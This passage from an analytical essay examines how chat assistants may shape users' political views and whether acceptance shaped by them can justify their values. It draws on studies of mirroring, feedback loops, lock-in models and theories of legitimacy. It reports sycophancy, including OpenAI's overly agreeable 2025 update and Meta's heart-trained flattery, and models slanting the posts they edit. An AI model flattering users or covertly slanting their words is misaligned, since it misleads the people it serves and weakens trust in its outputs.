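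Some models learn to mirror users more readily than others. Törnberg and colleagues also trained one copy of each model on feedback from both parties and told it which party each user belonged to. Mistral's model learned to give Democrats and Republicans different answers on about a fifth of new questions, while the small Qwen model did so on only 3–4%. In the earlier test with separate audiences, Qwen had split the most and Mistral the least. A model that can tailor its answers to each party may be less likely to favor one, but the researchers trained each model only once, so this pattern could easily be due to chance.

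Companies have a commercial reason to allow some mirroring. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research in which users preferred chatbots that shared their political views, although these chatbots left them less informed. It also reports that when a ChatGPT update made the assistant too agreeable, OpenAI withdrew it and promised to rely less on short-term user feedback.

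Sycophancy works against convergence only when it changes the answer's content. In the feminism experiment, GPT-4o was almost always sycophantic and still moved people's opinions. In the formula above, only a shift in the answer's position raises *m*, so an assistant that calls Denise's question excellent and then gives her the default answer has an *m* of zero.

In the United States, the effect is therefore probably uneven for now. People who reveal nothing about their politics get similar, mildly left-leaning answers from most assistants, which would tend to draw their opinions together. Conservatives who reveal their politics, or who use Grok, often get different answers. None of these studies tracked the opinions of a whole population, so it is unknown whether the public's views have become more or less varied.

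### Whether hegemony needs agreement

A critic could accept all this and still call the assistants hegemonic. Gramsci expected each social stratum to have its own common sense, and a leading group to make concessions outside its core interests. On this reading, hegemony needs only shared limits on which opinions count as reasonable. Denise and the shop steward can disagree about the weekly rate of sick pay without threatening the interests of those who profit from how the warehouse is run.

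Assistants that disagree with each other or mirror their users can still share such limits. In the Italian surrogacy study, left-wing and right-wing users got the same few frames. Grok and GPT backed opposite parties in the midterms, yet when they named a candidate, about 98% of Grok's choices and 99% of GPT's were Republicans or Democrats. American voters also choose mostly between those two parties, so the assistants can't have created that limit, though they may help to maintain it.

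Most of the experiments can't detect an assumption that all the assistants share, even if they find large political differences between them. In the training experiment, two copies of a model gave different answers, but both chose from options that Pew's pollsters had written. Stray and colleagues' approval scores compare two opposing sides, so they leave out any view that neither side holds.

If convergence, splitting and mirroring all count as hegemony, no finding about the variety of opinions could count against this version of the theory. Almost any public debate also has limits, and some of them, such as the refusal to treat slavery as an open question, are achievements. The critic would have to show that people who use assistants consider a narrower range of possibilities than similar people who don't, and that the missing possibilities would disadvantage a particular group. If the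 result from the Thanksgiving threads also held for sick pay or taxation, and users raised more possibilities than non-users, the claim about shared limits would be hard to defend.

Splitting could also undermine the claim if it went far enough. Users whose assistants disagree about the right level of tax still share a debate. But if one group learned from its assistant that an election was honest and another learned that it was stolen, the two groups would no longer agree on who had the right to govern, and it would be hard to say that any single group led them both by consent.

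## How users' views return to the models

Companies retrain their assistants regularly, partly on text from the web and partly on how users responded to earlier versions. Denise can therefore influence the next model with opinions she took from the last one. Suppose she picked up the idea that sick pay must not discourage people from going back to work. She might repeat it in an online forum, where a company's crawler collects it, or give the next answer that contains it a thumbs-up. An assistant that polishes her message to the shop steward might add it. She might also come to judge any answer without it as incomplete.

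### Training on text that models wrote

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models. After correcting for AI-detection errors, they estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

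The share is lowest on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive (11.6%), and highest on the least connected (27.5%), which include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Such pages contain little about sick pay, and developers filter what they crawl, so a quarter of all pages makes up less than a quarter of what a model learns about contested questions.

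Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, tested what such text does to later models. They trained a small model on human posts, had it write new ones, mixed these with fresh human posts and trained the next model on the mixture. They repeated this for twenty generations. On one collection of tweets, little changed when models wrote a sixteenth of the new material. Quality and variety fell as that share rose to about half, then levelled off. Both fell less on other collections. The political lean of the texts could grow, shrink or reverse, depending on how the human posts leaned. At least in models this small, recycled text doesn't always lock in a model's values the way Zuckerman fears.

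### Training on users' reactions

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the policies of six American developers and found that all six trained on users' chats by default, and some offered no way to opt out. Companies are also collecting more kinds of data. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) reports that Google will train on photos and other material that people upload through Search unless they object.

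Two companies have described how they use users' reactions in preference training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's use of the heart that people can attach to a chatbot's reply, which only about 0.1% of replies receive. Meta trained a reward model to predict hearts and added its score to the scores for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, models got 9.7% more hearts when the added score had a small weight and 28% more when it had a larger one. Their tone also became bubblier, and too much weight on hearts could produce a model that kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

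OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the overly agreeable ChatGPT update of April 2025 was trained with an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Neither company was trying to learn its users' politics, but a user who gives a reply a heart rewards everything in it. If Denise gives a heart to an answer about sick pay because she likes its friendly tone, she also rewards its assumptions about people who stay at home.

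### Editing what people say to each other

LinkedIn offered for more than two years to improve members' posts with a language model, but has since dropped the feature. On X, users can ask Grok to explain someone else's post. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examines both kinds of help. The researchers told nine models to draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. Google's Gemma 3 made the posts it improved more favourable to abortion, feminism and every other topic in that test except atheism. Most of the other models behaved similarly.

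Atheism is an exception. The models described it favorably when asked directly but tended to slant posts against it when editing them, which a test of default answers would not have shown.

The researchers had Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts five times each, using X's published instructions. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the writer's stance and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the stance and 4% opposed it. Much of the difference came from a single instruction to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, neither the extra support for pro-life posts nor the extra opposition to pro-choice posts was statistically significant.

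This slant can reach people who never use an assistant, because they read the edited posts. The posts also become web text that companies may later use to train models.

### A change in the standard

People's standards for AI answers change, at least for quality. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on models whose versions did not change. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, presumably because they had used better AI elsewhere.

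The votes don't show whether people's idea of a fair answer about abortion changed too. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat, which is some evidence of stability. Preference training relies largely on such comparisons, so a general rise in standards may have little effect on it.

A standard can also change without any rater changing her mind. *Technohybridism* (2026) suggests that people sometimes accept a machine's wording because it is available rather than because it fits, and that institutions may then write it into rubrics, style guides and model answers. This is a theoretical proposal, but *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that model-written text already affects the criteria applied to scientific papers in AI. If a company's staff used an assistant to help draft their instructions to raters, the assistant's description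 of a good answer could become the official one.

### The lock-in model

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask what happens when users and an assistant keep learning from each other. They fear lock-in, where a belief becomes dominant and contrary evidence can no longer dislodge it.

In the model, one assistant and *n* users try to estimate an unknown number, such as how many extra days people would take off if sick pay rose by a tenth. In every round, each user makes a new observation with some random error. The users report their estimates and confidence to the assistant. The assistant combines the reports and broadcasts the result, and each user combines the broadcast with her own observations. The weight *λ*₁ is how much the assistant trusts each user's stated confidence, and *λ*₂ is how much each user trusts the assistant's. A weight of 1 leaves the stated confidence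 unchanged, and a weight of 0.1 cuts it to a tenth.

Denise treats the broadcast as an independent source, although it already includes her earlier report. When she adds it to her observations, she counts her own evidence twice. She then reports her inflated confidence to the assistant, which passes it on to everyone else, and they count the same evidence again.

On each trip through the assistant, one unit of the users' confidence comes back as *n* × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ units. If that product is 0.5, the echo of an old observation shrinks to a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and new observations keep their influence. If the product is 2, the echo doubles on every trip while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so the earliest beliefs soon swamp anything that users observe later. Lock-in therefore occurs when

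*n* × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1

For 100 users, the model predicts the following:

| Weight on each user (*λ*₁) | Weight on the assistant (*λ*₂) | Product | Long-run belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Approaches the truth |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | Approaches the truth, but users become overconfident |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | Settles on a false value |

The overconfidence in the middle row comes from Qiu and colleagues' numerical simulations. Their theorem covers only where the beliefs end up.

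"False" here means only that the belief never reaches the exact truth. The average of 100 independent observations is typically a tenth as far from the truth as a single observation, so users could lock in a belief that is nearly right. The danger is greater if users share an error from the start, for instance because they all read the same newspapers.

### Simulated agents and real conversations

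Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in natural language. GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that read all the opinions and advised each person. On all four topics tested, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1 within 200 rounds. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court, the simulated people began in two camps and ended at about 0.9.

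The agents' instructions may have produced much of this result. They stated that the authority had expertise, forbade the agents to say "it's a complex issue" and required an unambiguous stance in under ten words. The simulation does show that opinions can converge when an authority learns only from the people it advises, but it can't show that a belief would survive evidence against it, because the agents received no new evidence.

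The researchers studied real conversations in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

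Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both trends were statistically significant. Of six measures of diversity, three rose significantly among GPT-3.5 Turbo's users and two fell significantly. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have been discovering more uses for the model. They also considered whether users had moved certain tasks from one model to the other, but thought this couldn't fully explain the difference in moral and political concepts.

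The evidence for a feedback loop comes from the dates when the website switched to a new model version. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at all three switches. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures again pointed to a loss in diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

Three dates are a small sample, and people may simply use a new version for different tasks. The measure also tracks what people talk about, not what they believe. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred.

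### Where the model fits badly

If the weights stayed fixed as the number of users grew, lock-in would be almost inevitable. With a billion users and both weights at 0.0001, the product would be 10. But people and companies don't give every additional voice the same weight, and Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that trust tends to fall as groups grow. If training averages the beliefs of *n* users, each user gets a weight of 1/*n*, and the product is *λ*₂ however many users there are. It stays below 1 as long as users trust the assistant less than themselves.

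Real preference training is probably closer to averaging, because more ratings make the estimate of raters' preferences more precise without making the preferences themselves stronger. But training can still exaggerate those preferences. In the simplified training described at the start, a 60–40 split among raters became 98–2 in the answers. An assistant that turns mild agreement into near-certainty could keep a loop going even if each user had very little weight.

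The model also leaves out conversations between users. The general version of the theorem allows for them, and a short calculation shows how they change the condition. If each user gives other users' beliefs a total weight of *h*, lock-in occurs when

*n* × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ + *h* > 1

With weights of 0.1 and 0.05, 100 users who never talk to each other reach a sum of 0.5 and don't lock in. If they also give one another a total weight of 0.6, the sum rises to 1.1 and they do. Talking makes lock-in more likely here because nobody asks where a belief came from. In the canteen, Tom can ask Denise where she got hers, and if she says ChatGPT, he can decide not to count it again.

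A deeper problem is that the theorem assumes a true value. The number of extra days people would take off has one, but how much a society owes to people who are too ill to work may not. Without one, the theorem can't show that the users' final belief is false. People could still become far more confident than their reasons justify and stop responding to new reasons, which would be a fault in any belief. But showing that this happens on contested questions would require a different model, in which people exchange reasons instead of estimates.

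### When the assistant sits between people

Tsirtsis and colleagues published a model in May 2026 that places opinions on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In each round, people combine their starting opinion, weighted by their stubbornness *s*, with the opinions they see in other people's posts. An assistant edits every post, moving it a fraction *g* of the way towards the position the assistant treats as neutral. The researchers compare the assistant to an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everyone and never changes its mind. The model does not require a true value or any trust in the assistant.

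If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence each other equally, the average opinion eventually shifts by the effect of a single edit multiplied by

(1 − *s*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*g*)

Suppose the public's average is 0.5, the assistant's neutral position is 0.7 and *g* is 0.1. One round of editing moves the average post by 0.02. With *s* at 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.9 and the public ends up 0.038 further in favour. With *s* at 0.1, the multiplier is 4.7 and the shift is about 0.095. A slant too small to notice in any one post can therefore visibly shift an easily swayed public.

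In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, the eventual shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. A ratio like this can be large simply because the one-off bias is close to zero. The researchers assumed rather than measured how stubborn people are and how many use the editing tool.

The model adds a way for people to be affected without consulting an assistant. But the assistant's neutral position stays fixed whatever the public comes to think, so the public's views don't feed back into the assistant.

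*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a population whose members learn from each other and from an AI that retrains on their beliefs. Each person starts with one piece of evidence about a true value, and the population always reaches a consensus. The paper measures how far that consensus lies from the average of all the original evidence. If the AI updates too quickly, it mostly picks up beliefs it has just helped to form, along with the excess influence of the majority group. No way of weighting the groups then reliably brings the consensus closer to that average than having no AI, across the range of societies considered. If the AI updates slowly enough, some weightings do. Separate AI systems for particular communities or subjects always help, even with fast updating.

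This is a theoretical argument for community-built models like those Zuckerman wants, though it concerns learning facts. It also suggests that a company could reduce the risk by waiting longer before training on new opinions.

### How ratings can become ratification

Ratification occurs when an assistant's built-in values help form people's views and those people then appear to endorse the values. It is more modest than lock-in and doesn't need runaway confidence or a true value.

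Suppose Denise has spent a year reading a chat assistant's answers that present sick pay as a balance between helping the ill and keeping people at work. The company that develops the assistant then shows her two new answers and asks which is better. One presents the same balance. The other starts with the injuries that warehouse work causes and discusses what employers owe the people they injure. The second answer seems slanted to her, so she picks the first. Her rating is sincere, but when the company treats it as independent evidence that the familiar answer is fair, it overlooks that its own earlier answers partly shaped her judgment.

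Experiments have found that people adopt an assistant's view, at least for a while, often without noticing. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer responses that agree with them. A person who has moved towards the assistant's view should therefore tend to rate later responses more highly if they express that view.

Ratings are also less reliable evidence of users' preferences than developers usually assume. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and many went on to justify the answer they had rejected. If people hold their preferences so loosely, a year of similar answers could plausibly influence them, although most of Wu's examples did not involve matters people care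 deeply about.

Companies treat ratings as approval. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April 2025, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and later said this was "the wrong call". At Meta, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual heart reactions across ten model versions, and recommended using the prediction, along with other checks, to decide which versions to release. OpenAI's mistake came to light within days because the flattery was obvious, but users seldom notice a bias they share.

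The usual remedies for biased feedback don't help much if assistants have already shaped the raters' views. Pooling ratings from both parties kept simulated assistants from drifting apart, but members of both parties may have read the same kind of answers for years. Tests that define neutrality as equal approval have the same weakness. Hiring new raters may not help either, since newcomers to Chatbot Arena already had changed standards when they arrived.

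### What researchers have measured, and an experiment

No published study appears to have measured ratification from start to finish. The closest is *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some of whom could see a model's suggestions. The suggestions moved people's labels towards the model's and made people more confident. When the researchers graded the model against these labels, its score on some labels rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, because people had partly copied it. But they could see the suggestions while they worked, whereas ratification would require answers read weeks or months earlier to have an effect.

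Other studies show that the longer version is feasible. *PRISM-X* (2026) brought back people who had rated models two years earlier and had them discuss controversial subjects with new models. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people ask a model for advice every day for five days. The paper attributed several changes in how they related to the model mainly to repeated exposure rather than personalization. Neither study tested whether people's idea of a reasonable answer had moved towards the answers they had read.

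An experiment could test whether an assistant's framing affects users' views by giving two randomly chosen groups the same assistant for three months. Whenever sick pay or one of nine other contested subjects came up, the first group's assistant would use one familiar frame, such as the incentive to work, and the second group's would use another, such as the harm that work does. Weekly tasks, like drafting a letter to an employer, would make sure that the subjects came up. Because the experiment compares two versions, it would not need people who have never used an assistant. A third group could read newspaper articles that use the first frame, to show whether an assistant has more effect than older media.

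Two weeks after the last task, participants would choose between pairs of answers from a model none of them had used. The two answers would be equally long and accurate and differ only in frame. Participants would also say whether each answer was reasonable and give their own opinion on the policy, before and after the three months. That would show whether they only came to agree with the assistant or also began to find the other frame unreasonable. Some pairs should be about recipes or spreadsheets, because people may be growing pickier about answers in general.

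Suppose 56% of the first group and 50% of the second chose the answer about incentives. If everyone made only one choice, the study would need about 1,100 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. The simplified training described at the start, with a penalty weight of 0.1, would widen the gap. A model trained on the first group's choices would use the incentive frame about 92% of the time, and one trained on the second group's would use it 50% of the time. The researchers should therefore also train one copy of a model on each group's choices and measure how much the copies differ in practice.

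If the two groups made similar choices, developers could treat ratings on these subjects as more independent than the critics suppose, at least after three months of use. A company that runs an assistant could do the experiment most easily, since it already tests different versions on its users. Outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies, which Qiu and colleagues suggest for testing feedback loops. They would need to get participants' consent in advance and tell them afterwards which frame they had read.

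## Whether acceptance shaped by assistants can justify their values

Suppose critics attack a company over its assistant's answers on sick pay, and the company replies that 85% of users rate those answers as fair. The figure is good evidence that people find the assistant acceptable, but the company is using it to support the further claim that the answers really are fair.

Political theorists use the word "legitimacy" in two senses. In the sociological sense, which comes from Max Weber, a power is legitimate when the people who live under it believe it is rightful. In the normative sense, it is legitimate only if it is in fact rightful, whatever anyone believes. The subjects of absolute monarchs often believed their rule was rightful, though on most modern views it was not. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the sociological sense and separates legitimacy from whether an AI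 system works well. Social media gave people far more ways to speak and organize, yet many came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules. Abiri thinks that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy for the same reason.

A survey can measure sociological legitimacy, but inferring normative legitimacy from it requires a further argument. The critics' sixth claim is that this argument fails when the assistants helped produce the survey's results.

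### The argument and its premises

1. Acceptance supports a set of values only if it is suitably independent of those values.
2. Assistants help to produce the acceptance of their own values.
3. That acceptance therefore gives the values little support.

The first premise applies to evidence in general. If a teacher copies the answer key from one pupil's paper, that pupil will get full marks, but the marks won't be evidence of what the pupil knows. The second premise describes ratification, which nobody has yet measured from start to finish, so the conclusion depends on how strong that effect turns out to be.

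If an assistant wins people over whether or not its answer is fair, their approval becomes weaker evidence that the answer is fair. Suppose, for illustration, that without the assistant's influence, 80% of people would approve of a fair default answer and 40% of an unfair one. One person's approval is then twice as likely if the answer is fair. If the assistant wins over half of the would-be objectors in each case, approval rises to 90% for the fair answer and 70% for the unfair one, and one person's approval is only about 1.3 times as likely if the answer is fair. An objection remains equally strong evidence of unfairness, because it is three times as likely if the answer is unfair, both without the assistant's influence (60% against 20%) and with it (30% against 10%).

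A large survey could easily tell 90% from 70%, but that helps only if somebody knows what share of objectors the assistant wins over. If it wins over five in six, the unfair answer also reaches 90%. A long experiment with two different framings, like the one proposed at the end of the last section, would help to measure that share.

Acceptance can also matter as permission. A surgeon needs a patient's consent even when the operation is a good idea, and the consent doesn't count if the surgeon misled her about the risks. Some theories of government treat citizens' consent the same way. But people who accept an app's terms of service haven't agreed to any particular way of framing sick pay, so companies mostly have to rely on acceptance as evidence. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences in general as evidence. On its account, they are relevant to how an AI should behave, but they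 can be prejudiced or uninformed, so somebody still needs a procedure for evaluating them.

### Williams's critical theory principle

The philosopher Bernard Williams (*In the Beginning Was the Deed*, 2005) argues that a legitimate state must first provide order and safety. A reign of terror might stop people from attacking each other, but it would leave them just as afraid, so a state also owes everyone it claims authority over a justification beyond its own strength.

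People sometimes accept a justification because the state has drilled it into them. Williams therefore added what he called the critical theory principle, after the tradition of social thought that studies how societies produce the beliefs that sustain them. Under this principle, people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if it was produced by the coercive power being justified. Williams thought the principle was plainly sound and that the difficulty was deciding what counts as "produced by".

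In earlier work he had suggested testing a belief by asking whether people would give it up if they properly understood how they came to hold it. For example, serfs who believe that their lord's rule is just might realize that they believe it only because the priests taught it to them, and that the priests' authority comes from the same order the priests are defending. They might also see that the priests would sincerely teach this even if it were false, because the priests benefit from it. The serfs would then have no reason left to take the priests' word for it.

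Most schooling passes the test. The law requires children to attend geography lessons too, but teachers have no obvious motive to teach the wrong capital cities, and children can learn other ways to check the facts from the lessons themselves.

Denise believes that sick pay must not discourage people from working, partly because an assistant put it that way. She might reconsider if she found this out, but the company gains nothing obvious from her opinion. She also believes that the assistant is fair on such subjects. She judges its fairness partly by standards she picked up from it, and the company profits from her trust. Williams's test therefore counts much more strongly against her trust in the assistant than against her opinion on sick pay. It would count even more strongly against a belief that AI companies shouldn't have to pay for their training text.

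The principle is hard to apply here partly because the company doesn't coerce Denise. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, addresses this problem by arguing that the principle is about knowledge. It rules out circular reasoning, in which people rely on a source to establish that the same source is reliable. Aytac points out that this can happen without domination. Some citizens accept their government's story because its power over other people has become part of their own identity, which biases them even though nobody has coerced them.

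Aytac concludes that Williams should have narrowed the principle, because a theory of state legitimacy should pick out only cases of domination. The distinction is also useful for assistants, because Denise's approval can be circular, and therefore poor evidence, even if nobody has wronged her. In that case, the argument deprives the companies of one defence but doesn't show that the assistants are illegitimate.

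The clearest case of circular acceptance is a model endorsing the values it was trained on. Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. It hopes Claude will endorse these values after careful reflection, and it asks current models for feedback. Anthropic says it wants this endorsement because it is good for Claude and because values imposed by others "seem likely to be brittle". Both reasons would hold even if Claude's agreement were no evidence that the values are right. Anthropic also wants to know where Claude disagrees, and by the arithmetic above, it should learn more from an objection than from praise when the model was trained to agree.

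### Two countries with opposite defaults

Suppose two countries, Arden and Brack, have the same language, average income and mix of opinions, and each adopts a single chat assistant. Arden's assistant presents sick pay by default as a question of how to help the ill without discouraging work, while Brack's presents it as a question of what employers owe to people whose health the job has damaged. Twenty years later, 85% of people in each country call their own assistant fair and the other country's slanted.

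If the companies had swapped the assistants at the start, each public would have reached the other's verdict. Anyone in Arden who cites the 85% as a reason to prefer Arden's default has to explain why Brack's 85% isn't an equally good reason to prefer the opposite default.

A defender of the companies could reply that both defaults may be acceptable, like driving on the left or on the right. That is plausible for spelling or forms of address. But the two ways of framing sick pay will probably lead to different laws, and someone with an injured back will do better under one than the other.

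The 85% still has some value, because acceptance can rule out answers that people would never get used to, even if it can't be used to choose among the others. For example, a default that mocked people for being ill would probably have failed in both countries.

The example also assumes that assistants are very influential. In the experiment that tested models against debaters, deliberate persuasion had an effect of about 2 points out of 100 five to ten months later. If the assistants in Arden and Brack had persuaded only one person in twenty, swapping them would have changed few verdicts, and the 85% would mostly reflect standards that people already had. The strength of the argument depends on how much assistants change users' views in the long run, which is what researchers know least about.

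### An assistant that is right

Suppose chat assistants had existed in France in 1960, when the law still let a husband object to his wife taking a job. By default, one assistant explains that the law is wrong because a grown woman can judge her own interests as well as her husband can, and because a wife with no income can't easily leave a violent marriage. It also gives the usual defence of the law and replies to it. Within a few years most of the country agrees that the law is wrong.

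The assistant produced that agreement, but this doesn't make a Frenchwoman's belief worthless. Thinking so would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a belief's origin as settling whether it is true. The argument about acceptance avoids the fallacy because it doesn't claim that her belief is false. She can give the two reasons why the law was wrong, and they would be just as good if only a tenth of the country agreed with her. Her belief also passes Williams's test, because after learning where it came from she could go over the reasons again and keep it.

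A second assistant could have produced the same opinion by describing working wives warmly and never mentioning an objection. The opinion would still be correct, and a survey would give the same result. But people who learned how they had formed it would have good reason to reconsider, and a company might reverse their opinion just as easily by changing the assistant's tone. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to ask people for their reasons and for the best argument against their view.

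Asking people whether an assistant influenced them, or telling them that it did, isn't enough. In Sterling Williams-Ceci's writing experiments, telling people afterwards that the assistant was biased didn't undo the shift in their opinions. But those opinions might still fail Williams's test, because people who deny that an assistant affected them hardly understand how they came to hold their views. People also can't rely on feeling that they have heard good reasons, since inaccurate claims can persuade as well as accurate ones.

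### Whether schools and newspapers do the same

Every belief has social causes. If that were enough to discredit acceptance, no constitution or moral code would have any support, and neither would the critics' own opinions. Williams wrote that political convictions, including his own, come from an obscure mixture of earlier beliefs, passions and interests, but that this is no reason to give them up or to adopt somebody else's.

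But the argument objects only to standards shaped by the thing people are judging. Denise's rule about picket lines came from her grandfather, so she can use it to judge an assistant without circular reasoning. Most of today's adults formed their standards before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so their approval is still fairly independent. That will be less true of a child who is now eight. A survey of what the public considers a fair answer is therefore probably more useful today than it will be in twenty years, which is a good reason to conduct one soon.

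A stronger form of the objection is that schools and newspapers influence the standards people judge them by, and few people think this makes them illegitimate. State schools, for example, teach children to respect the state that runs them.

Schools and newspapers also shape the people who judge them, so the critic should discount approval of them in the same way. Former pupils' approval of the national curriculum is weak evidence that the curriculum is good. Governments seldom rely on it alone, because voters can replace the ministers responsible, and universities and employers complain when school leavers can't do algebra. Newspapers have rivals that point out their mistakes. Assistants have fewer such checks. Their users can't all see the same answer, and most of the leading models lean the same way on many American questions. However, Grok has publicly contradicted its owner, which few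 newspaper editors could do repeatedly and keep their jobs.

Gramsci didn't think consent was worthless just because institutions had helped to form it. In *Hegemony and Democracy in Gramsci's Prison Notebooks*, Riley describes hegemony as a rational kind of leadership that is inconceivable without pluralism and democracy. Riley compares it with Hegel's account of the modern state, which requires rational acceptance from its citizens, whereas a religion requires faith. Other scholars read the notebooks as a plan for revolutionary dictatorship, and Riley agrees with them that Gramsci remained a revolutionary. On Riley's reading, a Gramscian can't dismiss the public's acceptance of assistants without finding out whether people had the chance to reason about it and refuse.

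### People who comply without believing

In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), the sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner argued that Marxists had greatly exaggerated the influence of ruling ideas. Medieval peasants and Victorian workers largely had beliefs of their own. The dominant ideology mattered mainly to the ruling class, for instance by upholding the rules of marriage and inheritance that kept estates together. Workers went along with the system because they needed the wages.

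In the late 1970s, the political scientist James C. Scott studied a Malaysian rice-growing village where combine harvesters had taken away much of the poor villagers' work. The poor villagers were polite to the landowners but mocked their stinginess among themselves, and some stole rice or worked slowly. Scott later used the term "public transcript" for what subordinates say in front of the powerful and "hidden transcript" for what they say elsewhere. An observer who hears only the public transcript will think that subordinates consent when they are only being cautious.

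If assistants are like this, the second premise is wrong, because people use them without adopting their values. That would count against the Gramscian theory, but it wouldn't help the companies, because their 85% would then reflect politeness or convenience and support the values even less.

Scott also considered a weaker theory of ideological influence, in which people think an arrangement is inevitable but not that it is just. He called it plausible but rejected it, partly because serfs and slaves have often imagined a world with the ranks reversed. It could still be true of people who use assistants. Denise might find the assistant's answers on sick pay rather cold and assume that all such products talk like that. She would tell a survey that the answers are acceptable, meaning that she doesn't expect better ones.

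The cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who drew heavily on Gramsci, described in the 1970s three ways television viewers can interpret a message. Some accept it as the broadcaster intended. Others accept the general principle but make exceptions for their own situation, as a worker might agree that wage restraint is in the national interest and still go on strike. A third group rejects the framework and hears "class interest" whenever a minister says "national interest". Denise belongs to the second group when she agrees that benefits discourage work and then organizes a collection for Tom.

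Hall's viewers knew that a broadcaster was addressing them. Someone who accepts an assistant's suggestion for the next sentence of her own letter is less aware of being addressed. People may therefore resist an assistant's explicit opinions better than they resist its wording. Researchers could check this by asking groups of colleagues to discuss an assistant's answer with no company or interviewer listening, then comparing what they say with their ratings of it.

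### The words people use to work out what they want

*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) approaches the problem through the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that a norm is valid only if it could win the approval of everyone taking part in a practical discussion about it. This must be a real discussion, in which people can challenge one another's reasons and the terms in which others describe their own interests.

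Anyone who speaks in such a discussion implicitly claims that what she says is true, that it is right by shared norms and that she means it. In Monti's view, a chatbot can't stand behind any of these claims, because it doesn't share a world with the people it talks to and can't question the rules its developer gave it. Monti calls such systems "linguistic machines" because they act as speakers but aren't partners in the search for agreement.

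Assistants can still affect what their users want. Denise could say that Tom needs "support", "rest" or "compensation". A generous state might offer support, while an employer owes compensation. If every answer she reads uses "support", she may never work out that she thinks the warehouse should pay.

Monti calls this linguistic value capture, adapting a term from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. In Nguyen's account, a person has rich or half-formed values, an institution offers a simpler version, and the simpler version replaces them, as when someone who wanted to be healthy ends up pursuing a daily step count. Monti thinks chatbots can capture values without simplifying them so crudely, because they adapt their language to each user. Monti also sees a risk of domination, since companies can influence the words citizens use to deliberate and citizens have no say in it.

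This account exposes a weakness in Williams's test. Denise needs words to describe her belief before she can ask how she came by it, and those words may also come from the assistant. Williams saw a version of this problem when he wrote that almost any belief will pass if people examine it using only their present outlook. He expected something outside to push them beyond that outlook, as has often happened when a closed society meets strangers. But he didn't accept Habermas's remedy of imagining a discussion free from improper power, because even a good argument is a kind of power over the listener, and he doubted that anyone could say in advance which kinds are improper.

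Monti's case is mostly conceptual and includes no measurements of users' vocabulary. Monti also cites evidence that models express values erratically and change them with the context, which weakens the argument, because a model that keeps changing its vocabulary is unlikely to capture anyone else's. The danger therefore depends largely on companies or governments steering the models towards a consistent vocabulary, which Monti expects them to attempt. A lack of reciprocity can't be what makes assistants worse than older media, since Denise can ask an assistant for five other ways of describing what Tom is owed, which she couldn't ask of a television.

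### When acceptance would carry weight

Since the trouble lies in how people come to accept an assistant's values, better conditions could make their acceptance worth more.

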